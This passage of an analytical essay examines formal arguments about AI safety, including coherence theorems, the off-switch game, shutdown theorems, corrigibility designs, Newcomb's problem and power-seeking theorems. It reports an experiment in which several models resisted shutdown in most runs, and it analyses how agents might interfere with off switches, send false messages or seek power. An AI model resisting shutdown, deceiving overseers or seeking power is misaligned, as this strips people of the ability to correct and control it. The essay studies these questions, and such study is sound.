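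Limiting the first premise to agents with complete and transitive preferences would restore the condition. The complete class theorem comes close to proving this narrower premise. The argument would then need a new premise, that advanced agents have such preferences, which is what Thornley and the critics disagree about. Some critics replied that nobody had meant the stronger claim, and that an AI that violates the axioms only trivially is no less dangerous. Thornley responded that an agent can have any number of preferential gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, so the violations need not be trivial.

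Completeness is easy to assume by accident, as in this small theorem, which derives consistency from the absence of money pumps. Suppose a function gives, for any two situations, the amount an agent would pay to move from the first to the second, where a negative amount means the agent would have to receive money. Suppose also that the agent never pays a positive total over a round trip. Then if it would pay to move from x to y and from y to z, it would demand money to move from z back to x, because otherwise the three amounts would add up to more than zero.

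The proof is sound, but it assumes completeness without stating it as a premise. The function returns a number for every pair of situations, which means that the agent can assign a value to any move between them. In Lean, this assumption would be in the function's type. Readers could display the type, but they would still have to recognize it as an assumption about preferences.

### Would an agent complete its own preferences?

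Wentworth and Lorell offer a different reason to expect complete preferences. They argue that an agent that starts with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to close them. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either, so pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy correspond to A+, A and B.

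Because of the vetoes, the pair will refuse to move from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni, even though making both moves would please them both. They can do better by signing a contract in advance, under which John gives up his veto on the first move with some probability and David gives up his veto on the second with some other probability. If they choose the probabilities so that the chance of ending up with mushroom falls by ten percentage points, the chance of pepperoni rises by ten, and the chance of anchovy stays the same, both are better off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent can always gain by completing them until it becomes a utility maximizer.

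They present this as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. For example, John and David must expect the same offers and be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Petersen denies that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies at all. The loss in the pizza example comes from the veto rule, under which the pair accepts a topping only if both prefer it, and an agent that compares whole plans doesn't follow that rule.

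The sketch also has an unstated premise. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent ranks one option above another and cannot rank some third option against either, as with A+, A and B. They argue that all other preferences fit a utility function, and the only condition they mention is that the preferences contain no cycles. But the earlier agent, which prefers x to y and y to z and has no preference between x and z, meets that condition and isn't strongly incomplete. No utility function fits its preferences, because x and z would need the same utility, while x would need a higher utility than y, and y a higher utility than z.

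The proof sorts options into groups with no preferences inside them, then infers that all preferences between two groups point the same way. That inference requires transitivity. The pizza example is unaffected because the preferences shared by two people with consistent rankings are always transitive. For agents in general, though, transitivity is a hidden assumption in the strict sense, and leaving it unstated is much the same mistake that Thornley found in Omohundro's work. A formal proof would fail at this inference, and Nitpick could find the three-option countermodel.

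Training could also push a system toward complete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data for aligning AI systems generally have to pick one of two answers and cannot report that the answers are incomparable. A system trained on such data might learn complete preferences for reasons unrelated to avoiding losses.

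A related worry is that an agent might fill in its preferences just by following a rule like Thornley's or Petersen's. Each option it turns down limits what it may choose later, so after enough choices it could act as if it ranked everything. Thornley accepts that this can happen but says it may take a very long time. Petersen proves limits on it for agents that discover new options as they go, assuming that preference and comparability are both transitive. The options then fall into groups, and the agent can compare two options only if they are in the same group. It can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups. In the egg example, the groups are {A+, A} and {B}, so the choice between A+ and B stays open. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes from Thornley's and Petersen's work that rational agents need not be representable as expected-utility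 maximizers.

A critic of Petersen's article replied that the rule only moves the completion to the beginning. The agent picks one of several permissible plans at the start, then behaves as if it had the complete preferences that fit this plan. Petersen answers that the other plans were also permissible, so following one of them doesn't reveal a preference for it. The two sides could agree on every theorem in the article and still disagree about whether to define completion by what the agent was permitted to do or by what it goes on to do. The choice of definition matters for proposals that use preferential gaps to make an AI system accept shutdown.

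## What would a proof assistant find in arguments about AI systems that accept shutdown?

A corrigible agent accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Researchers have proved several theorems about when an AI agent would be corrigible, but none of the proofs seems to have been machine-checked. The closest machine-checked work is a Lean library by Duclaux and colleagues about programs that read each other's code. Most of the shutdown proofs are short, though, and reading them with a formalizer's care reveals several gaps, one of them serious.

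### The off-switch game

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether this reason disappears if the agent is unsure what people want. In their game, an AI system has a plan and wants whatever is best for a human, but it doesn't know what the plan is worth to that human. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the plan and wait for the human, who knows what the plan is worth, to allow it or press the off switch.

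Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI system does at least as well by waiting for a rational human's decision as by carrying out its plan immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the plan could be either good or bad. This is because a rational human stops the plan exactly when it is bad.

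If the human errs with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, so the AI prefers waiting to acting only if e is below 0.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the human's reliability to differ between good and bad plans. In the example, waiting is worth 3 if the human stops half of the good plans and all of the bad ones, and 4 if the human allows all of the good plans and half of the bad ones. If the human's answer is unrelated to the plan's value, waiting is worth no more than the better of acting and switching off.

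### The premises of a formal version

A formal statement of the theorem would need premises such as these:

- Remaining uncertainty. If the AI is sure that the plan is worth 10, waiting for a perfect human is only as good as acting, and the slightest doubt about the human tips the balance.
- A reliable human, at least in the AI's opinion. The e in 6 − 10e is the AI's estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong.
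- Shared payoffs. If carrying out the plan gives the AI a bonus of more than 10 that the human doesn't share, it prefers to act.
- Free waiting. In the example, a delay that costs more than 4 makes acting better.
- A human who knows what the plan is worth.
- An AI that values information in the usual way, by its effect on expected utility.

The premise about the human's knowledge would be easy to overlook, because it is in the type of a function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent the human's policy as a function from the plan's true value to a probability of allowing the plan, and a human who sees only part of the situation has no such policy.

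A Lean proof would also need the premise that the plan has a finite expected value, which is missing from the paper. Lean's library sets an expected value to 0 when it isn't well defined or finite. If a belief allowed extreme enough gains and losses, every option would have an expected value of 0 in Lean, and the proof that waiting is strictly better couldn't be completed.

A proof assistant would reject the paper's corollary that, when the AI is certain what the plan is worth, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational. If the plan is worth exactly 0, all the options are equally good, so waiting is optimal even if the human is irrational. The corollary also fails if the AI is sure the plan is worth 10 and the human allows every plan. That human isn't rational by the paper's definition, yet waiting is as good as acting. The formula in the proof also has its two cases swapped,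 and as written, it implies that waiting is never a mistake. The main theorem doesn't depend on the corollary or this formula.

The paper also claims more than its theorem proves. It states that the more uncertain the AI is, the stronger its incentive to preserve the off switch, but the graphs behind this claim assume a bell-shaped belief. A plan worth 1 with probability 0.999 and 1,001 with probability 0.001 is a counterexample. Its average value is 2, as in the example above, and its variance is about ten times as large, but the AI gains nothing by waiting because the plan can't be bad.

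### Learning and hidden information

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI might not defer to people: it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. Both are objections to the premises, so the proof remains valid.

If the human never errs, how the AI values information matters less, because waiting turns out at least as well as acting or switching off, whether the plan is good or bad. An agent therefore doesn't need to maximize expected utility to have a reason to wait. The assumption that it does becomes important when the human can err. With e at 0.1, waiting has an expected value of 5, but an agent that judges each option by its worst possible outcome will switch itself off, because waiting could end in −10. Whether the AI waits to learn what people prefer also depends on its beliefs about the human.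 If it wrongly believes e is 0.5, it will act at once even if the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same distribution for the plan's value and for the AI's belief about it, so a formalizer who copied this would be unable to describe a mistaken AI.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the premise that the human knows everything relevant. In one of their examples, an AI has obtained some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is installed, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

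| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because agreeing has an average payoff of −1, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4, which no other pair of policies matches. So an AI can have a reason to bypass the off switch even when the human is rational and both want the same thing.

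Giving the user more information doesn't always help. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask. If the user knows the whole number, the AI should ask about one type of code and run the other immediately.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits. In their introduction, they restate this as the claim that a rational AI "always defers to a more informed human", which is too strong because acting at once is also optimal if the plan is good in every case.

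### Thornley's shutdown theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often interfere with the button, even when this leaves them worse off.

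Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the conditions of the first theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two lotteries.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between parts of a lottery that it finds equally good.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
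- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Suppose someone will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone and 0.1 if the agent interferes. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, interfering raises the chance of the outcome it prefers from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent prefers the higher chance by the condition on chances, and it has no objection to the interference itself by the last condition, so it will interfere. An agent with the opposite preference will try to get the button pressed.

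The proof is valid, but a formalizer would have to state the condition on chances as a strict preference for a higher chance of the better lottery. If a higher chance only had to be at least as good, an agent could be indifferent between chances of 0.5 and 0.9 and would have no reason to interfere.

The theorem doesn't assume completeness, and it applies only if the agent has a preference between the two outcomes. It therefore allows the preferential gaps that came up in the coherence argument. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents, aiming to give them no preference between histories of different lengths. The agents learned to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs and to do nearly as well as possible within each.

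Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An agent that chooses between them at random collects 50.5 coins on average, while one that always takes the long run collects 100. Both agents get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for a run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained agents are "useful" by that definition but not in the everyday sense.

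### Is it the right problem?

Thorstad mainly challenges the use of such theorems to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Part of the challenge is a different definition, which replaces the button with a request to shut down, requires compliance only in specified circumstances, and allows the agent to cause its own shutdown. For the argument about catastrophe, the relevant circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to one. According to Thornley's theorem, an agent with a preference will either prevent or cause the button press. Thornley's definition counts both as failures, but under Thorstad's it is not a failure for an agent to have itself shut down to avert a catastrophe.

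Thorstad also questions the validity of a larger argument from the theorem to the conclusion that it is difficult to design competent agents that people could shut down before a catastrophe. The theorem doesn't establish which agents prefer to keep running, or what they prefer once someone has asked them to stop. A request is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that receives one may come to prefer shutdown. The theorem still holds for this agent but no longer predicts that the agent will resist. Proving that requests have this effect would require premises much like those of the off-switch game, including that the AI trusts the human's judgement and cares about the same outcomes. Neth's objections and the file-deletion example would then apply too.

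The remaining objection is to the premise that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered. An agent that respects people's wishes violates this premise because it cares whether it complies with a request or resists it, even if the consequences are otherwise the same. A formalizer would have to decide whether a history begins with the agent's first action or with the request, because the premise is much less plausible in the second case.

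What AI systems prefer after a request is an empirical question. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind separately eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

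### Several meanings of "corrigible"

"Corrigible" has more than one definition. Thorstad and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) both take their definitions from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, but they list different requirements. Thorstad's list includes not deceiving the programmers and repairing broken safety measures. Nayebi's list omits both, but adds that the agent must not seek its own shutdown and must otherwise pursue its normal goal. A theorem about one list can't be applied to the other without showing how the two are related.

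Whether the shutdown problem has a solution can depend on how it is defined. *only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* defines it for an agent that acts, learns whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. A utility function that gives 1 for exactly the desired behaviour and 0 for everything else is then a solution, and all other solutions lead to the same actions. A proof assistant should be able to verify this, but the same construction can make any agent count as a utility maximizer. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* requires more. The agent must be indifferent to shutdown, in a weak sense, and must choose sensibly between actions that leave the probability of shutdown unchanged. No agent can robustly and coherently do both.

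### Nayebi's five objectives

Nayebi's theorems promise more than the others, because they offer a design for a corrigible agent. They use a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which the AI can also send the human a message. The AI has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off.
2. Access to the switch: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
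3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well various other goals could be achieved.
5. The task itself.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the five objectives. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and any penalty for impact is −1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. According to Theorem 1, an AI that maximizes the sum always waits, never affects the switch, sends only true messages, has no impact that the fourth objective penalizes, and pursues the task within these limits.

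The proof that the AI waits is correct. Switching from acting to waiting gains the AI 14 points for deference and loses it at most 13 on everything else. The AI therefore waits however unreliable the human is, which is an advantage over the original off-switch game, but only because the designer rewards waiting directly. The rules of the game make the AI shut down when the human tells it to, so the theorem doesn't have to prove that it will.

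The guarantee about the switch is empty. Nayebi counts the switch as working if the AI reaches a shutdown state when it waits and is told to stop, but defines shutdown states to include every state the AI reaches this way. The switch therefore counts as working even after the AI has disabled it, and the penalty is 0 whatever the AI does. Lean would accept the guarantee almost at once, without using anything about the AI's objectives. Li's safety condition for an aligned AI had the same defect.

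The guarantee of truthfulness is false as stated. Suppose a plan is safe with probability 0.99, the AI has no further evidence, and the human allows the plan only if the AI calls it safe. A safe plan is worth 1, an unsafe one −1, and shutdown 0. Suppose also that nothing here affects the goals behind the impact penalty. The AI waits in either case, so only truthfulness and the task make a difference:

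- If it says nothing, it gets 4 points for truthfulness and 0 for the task.
- If it says that the plan is safe, it gets 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 for truthfulness and 0.98 for the task, or 4.90 in total.

The best policy is to say the plan is safe, which is false one time in a hundred. Nayebi's proof replaces every false message with a true one and leaves the rest unchanged. The AI can't do this, because it doesn't know which of its messages are false. In Lean the mistake would show up as a type error, since a policy takes only the AI's observation as input and the replacement also needs the true state of the world. The hidden assumption is that the AI can tell whether its messages are true. Restricting the AI to messages about what it has observed would repair this step.

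A strict ranking, in which no gain on the task could make up for any loss of truthfulness, would also keep the AI silent in this example. In the forum post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi writes that the objectives must be combined "lexicographically, not merely linearly", meaning by such a ranking, but the formula in Theorem 1 is a weighted sum. Like the agent that puts avoiding death before money, an AI with a strict ranking generally has no utility function, and no weights can reproduce its preferences when probabilities can be arbitrarily small.

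A reader of the post objected that an AI with strictly ranked objectives would in practice consider only the top one unless it was certain how its actions would affect that objective. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives are one-step tests that don't depend on predictions about the future. That answers the objection for waiting but not for truthfulness, because whether a statement is true can depend on facts the AI hasn't observed.

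Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind, and presents the five objectives as the way around this. But their weighted sum is itself a single number, so the two theorems are compatible only because they concern different environments. In the impossibility proof, the agent can permanently replace its rewards with a higher constant, which it cannot do in the game in Theorem 1.

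The guarantee of low impact needs a further premise, that the AI always has an option with no penalty. Suppose the plan is to delete a file, one of the other goals is to keep that file, and the human allows everything. The AI then incurs the penalty whatever it says. The condition on the weights is also ambiguous. It refers to the "smallest negative value" of the penalty, which must mean the mildest penalty, because a weight chosen for the most severe one may be too low to deter milder impacts.

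Theorem 3 extends the results to many rounds and to objectives that the AI has learned imperfectly. It requires the margin by which each safety objective wins in one round to exceed any possible change in later rounds. Given the order of the weights, this is possible only if the AI values each round at less than one ninth of the round before. Reinforcement learning commonly uses a discount factor of 0.9 or more. Nayebi acknowledges a difficulty for factors of one half and above, and suggests limiting the size of the rewards in those cases. If the factor is fixed at, say, 0.4, the conditions are linear inequalities in the weights, and an SMT solver would show that they have no solution.

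Nayebi proves by example that even a perfectly corrigible AI can do harm. If the plan is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human allows everything, the AI waits, receives permission and makes things worse. Nayebi therefore adds the premises that the human stops any plan that looks worse than shutdown and that shutdown is not harmful on average. For a single round, these premises guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average, and this still holds if there are small errors in what the AI has learned. For many rounds, the stated condition can hold only if every safe round achieves the highest possible task value and the AI has made no errors.

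## Which disputes would survive a fully checked proof?

Many of the flaws in the shutdown theorems would stop a formal proof, because a premise is missing or a step is false. In other disputes, people can agree that the definitions are faithful, accept every line of a checked proof, and still disagree. One example is the long-running dispute about what an agent should do in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice. Another is the dispute about what AI systems will do that arose from the power-seeking theorems, which some researchers cite as evidence that advanced AI systems will try to take control from people.

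### Newcomb's problem

In a problem Robert Nozick published in 1969, you face two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if they expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if they expected you to take both.

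Under evidential decision theory, your choice counts as evidence about the prediction:

- Taking only B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Under causal decision theory, the contents of box B are a fixed fact that your choice can't change. Let p be the probability that the box is full:

- Taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000.
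- Taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is.

Both calculations are correct. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write them as versions of one expected-utility formula, with probabilities taken from a hypothetical case where the agent performs the act. The theories differ in how they construct that case. An evidential agent updates all its beliefs as if it had learned that it performs the act. A causal agent changes only the act and whatever the act causes. A proof assistant would accept a proof that the evidential agent takes one box and a proof that the causal agent takes two. These theorems don't conflict, because they define expected utility differently.

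An experiment would not settle the matter either. Both sides expect that people who take one box will usually leave with a million dollars and people who take both with a thousand. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the predictor rewards irrational people.

### What a formal version would pin down

The usual argument for taking both boxes is that you get $1,000 more whatever box B contains. This form of argument is not valid in general. Whether you pass an exam or fail it, you might prefer not to have spent the week studying, but it doesn't follow that you shouldn't study. The argument needs the premise that the probability of each state of the world is the same whichever act you choose. In a proof assistant, that premise would appear as an open goal. The premise is true in Newcomb's problem if the probabilities are causal, because box B is then full with probability p whichever act you choose.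 It is false if they are evidential, because the probability that box B is full is then 0.99 if you take only box B and 0.01 if you take both. The two sides therefore disagree about how to define "probable" and can accept the rest of the proof.

The evidential calculation also has a hidden assumption. The figure of $990,000 requires the predictor to be right 99% of the time about each kind of chooser, not just 99% of the time overall. Suppose 99% of people take both boxes and the predictor predicts that everyone will. It is right 99% of the time, but anyone who takes only box B finds it empty, so an evidential agent would take both. Yudkowsky and Soares's model rules this case out by making the predictor's accuracy independent of the choice.

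A formalizer would also have to decide what happens when an agent is certain that it will take both boxes. Taking only B then has probability zero, and Yudkowsky and Soares ignore such acts. Lean treats any number divided by zero as 0, so a careless definition would give these acts an expected utility of 0. They would then look like the best choice whenever all the other options had negative expected utility.

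*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) argues that the problem as usually stated does not specify which of two games you are playing. In one, the predictor's accuracy is fixed and you choose how likely you are to take only box B. In the other, the probability of each prediction is fixed and you choose independently of it. Combining the two produces a contradiction. If the predictor expects one-boxing with probability 0.5 and is right 99% of the time about each kind of chooser, you must take one box with probability exactly 0.5, so you have no choice left to make. A proof assistant could verify this, and the paper presents it as the resolution of the paradox. But each game is consistent on its own, so people can still disagree about which one describes someone facing the boxes.

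Another approach is to compare how well the theories perform. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines evidential and causal decision theory in one framework and proposes a third theory, in which agents maximize a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. Under certain assumptions, this theory is optimal by a measure based on hypothetically imposing a decision theory on a whole population. Someone who prefers another theory can accept the proof but reject that measure.

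### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares think a rational agent takes only box B, but they reject evidential decision theory because of an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent who would enjoy smoking abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A causal agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory under which an agent smokes and also takes only box B.

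Their proposal, functional decision theory, relies on what they call subjunctive dependence. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048 because they compute the same mathematical function, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function. A functional agent asks which output of that function would have the best results if the output changed everywhere at once, including in the predictor's model. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, as in the evidential calculation. The lesion contains no model of the agent, so the agent calculates the same risk of cancer whether it smokes or not, and it chooses to smoke.

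The output of a function is a mathematical fact, so if the agent's function returns "one box", supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares would need an operation that updates beliefs as if a false mathematical sentence were true, and they concede that it isn't clear how to define one. They therefore assume that the agent already has a graph of everything that depends on its function's output. They call working out such graphs from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

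If someone formalizing the theory in Lean defines the decision function as an ordinary program that returns "one box", supposing that it returns "two boxes" contradicts the definition. From that contradiction, Lean would accept a proof that taking both boxes yields $11,000 and another that it yields a billion. If they take the graph as an input instead, they can easily prove that the agent takes one box when the prediction depends on its function and two when it doesn't, but neither proof helps them find the right graph.

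The formalizer can avoid impossible suppositions by describing the whole situation as a program that takes a policy as input and runs it twice, once to make the prediction and once to make the choice. One can then compare policies by ordinary calculation, as in the games between programs that read each other's code. But this builds the disputed dependence into the definition of the problem, because the predictor automatically runs whichever policy is under consideration. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea and point out that a real predictor models the agent's actual function. To evaluate a different function, the agent still has to imagine the predictor responding as if the agent's actual function had behaved differently.

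### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published the objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz notes that when mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, argue in their paper that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is imperfect, because those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an agent using functional decision theory may be almost certain of its own output.

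Schwarz also doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that their theory is covered by James Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected-utility maximization from conditions on preferences and beliefs. The theorem assumes coherent probabilities, but an agent that is certain of both the axioms of arithmetic and a sentence they refute has incoherent ones. Formalization could settle this dispute once someone supplied the missing definition, because applying Joyce's theorem in a proof assistant would require proving that its premises hold.

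Other objections would survive a fully checked proof. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a one-time payment of $1. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz considers this insane, since you are already being blackmailed, but adds, "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

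Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that agents who follow functional decision theory achieve more utility. Schwarz answers that this depends on the comparison. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, however, people known to refuse may do better because they face fewer blackmailers. A formal definition of "does better" would have to specify which people and situations to compare, and each side could then prove that its theory wins under its own definition.

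Even the lifetime comparison can favour causal agents. In one of Schwarz's examples, you know that having children would make you miserable, and you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you would probably not exist. You would rather exist miserably than not exist, so under functional decision theory you have children, and your life is worse than a causal agent's would be.

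### A power-seeking theorem

Because power is useful for many goals, Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others expect AI systems with very different goals to seek it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove several theorems about this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between finitely many states, and a reward function gives each state a number.

One of their results concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time, so rewards collected on the way to a final state don't matter. Suppose the agent can reach and stay in a state x, and can also reach and stay in at least one other state. Applied to individual reward functions, the result is as follows:

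- Take any reward function R, and consider all the different reward functions that result from rearranging its numbers among the states.
- Count those for which staying in x forever is not optimal. Then count those for which nothing except staying in x is optimal.
- The first count is at least as large as the second. If there is a third state in which the agent can stay, the first count is strictly larger for some choices of R.

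Suppose x is shutdown, and the agent can move from its starting state to "off", A or B, and then stays there. R gives 3 to "off", 2 to A, 1 to B and 0 to the starting state. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four states. In 8 of them, "off" has a higher reward than A and B, so the agent shuts down. In the other 16, it avoids shutdown. The theorem therefore holds for R, even though an agent with reward function R shuts down immediately.

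Turner and colleagues summarize such results by saying that "most reward functions" make it optimal to seek power. Their unusual definition of "most" considers the rearrangements of each reward function separately, weights them equally, and allows ties. A reward function that gives every state the same reward therefore satisfies the definition, with zero rearrangements favouring either side. They compare the count to a vote among the rearrangements and warn against combining the results of separate votes, because the rearrangements that favour A over B need not be the ones that favour B over C.

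Exact definitions also answer the complaint that the theorems are tautologies. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could achieve from there over a range of reward functions. More power in this sense is not always optimal. Suppose one road leads to three towns and another leads to two of them by a shorter route. The first road offers more options, but if each town is equally likely to be the best and longer trips lower the reward, the second is the better choice two times out of three. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal counterexample with the same odds.

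### From rearrangements to real systems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, does not dispute the proofs but objects that the argument for an AI catastrophe needs a much stronger conclusion. Power can be useful for many goals without agents with those goals pursuing it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them would rob a bank to get it. The argument needs the further claim that many AI agents would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

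Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents", but the theorem about shutdown does not establish this. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a formal account of when power-seeking disempowers others.

Thorstad also questions whether counting rearrangements can predict behaviour. An agent acts on its own reward function, and what it would do with a different one is irrelevant unless it could easily have ended up with that one. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who prefers robbery, so half of the rearrangements favour a crime. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, with even lower values, 18 of the 24 rearrangements favour a crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one.

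The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 98 states and the only alternatives are A and B. For any reward function that gives every state a different reward, 98% of the rearrangements put the highest reward in Dreamland. If AI systems would go there, the danger is easy to fix. If a sophisticated agent would regard all 98 states as much like being switched off, then we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states, either here or in the original theorem.

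The best reply comes from *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), which asks what we can predict about an expected-utility maximizer if we know nothing about its goals. The paper represents this ignorance as a probability distribution over utility functions that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no range of utility functions and gives zero probability to complete indifference. If one option leaves open every outcome that another does, and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first.

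This result avoids the Dreamland problem in at least one important case. If an active agent can still enter Dreamland later without losing anything, staying active is at least as good for every possible goal, however many states Dreamland has.

Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose an agent faces two options, each with the same four possible outcomes. Option 1 lets it exclude one outcome and gives it one of the other three at random. Option 2 lets it pick an outcome, which it gets with probability 1/2, and it gets each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers option 1, which has an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 for option 2. An agent that wants only one particular outcome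 prefers option 2, which has an expected utility of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for option 1. The option an unknown agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is.

The theorems are more informative about an agent that could gain almost complete control, because such control would let it bring about nearly any outcome it wanted. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be alarming, but explicitly does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

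Later theorems relax other assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the results from optimal agents to others, including some that learn from experience. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that, under their assumptions, an agent whose goals fit the rewards it received in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This setup is closer to how developers build AI systems, but many goals may fit the same training rewards, and how likely the agent is to avoid shutdown still depends on how probable each goal is.

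Formalization would make this missing premise visible. To prove in Lean that a trained system will probably avoid shutdown, someone would need a probability distribution over the reward functions that training might produce, but the theorem gives only a count. The simplest way to get a distribution from the count is to assume that training is equally likely to produce any rearrangement of R. In the example with "off", A and B, the probability of avoiding shutdown is then 2/3. If training instead produces R itself nine times out of ten and a random rearrangement otherwise, the probability falls to about 7%.

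Turner and colleagues accept that designers "usually try to specify a good reward function", but suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, responds that this suspicion needs its own argument. Both sides could therefore accept every theorem and still disagree about how often training misses its target, and how badly. Experiments such as those in which several models resisted shutdown are relevant to that question. Even a 7% chance of avoiding shutdown would be serious if avoiding shutdown usually led to the loss of human control, but a formal proof would have to list that link as a separate premise.

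## What does formalization cost now that AI can write the proofs?

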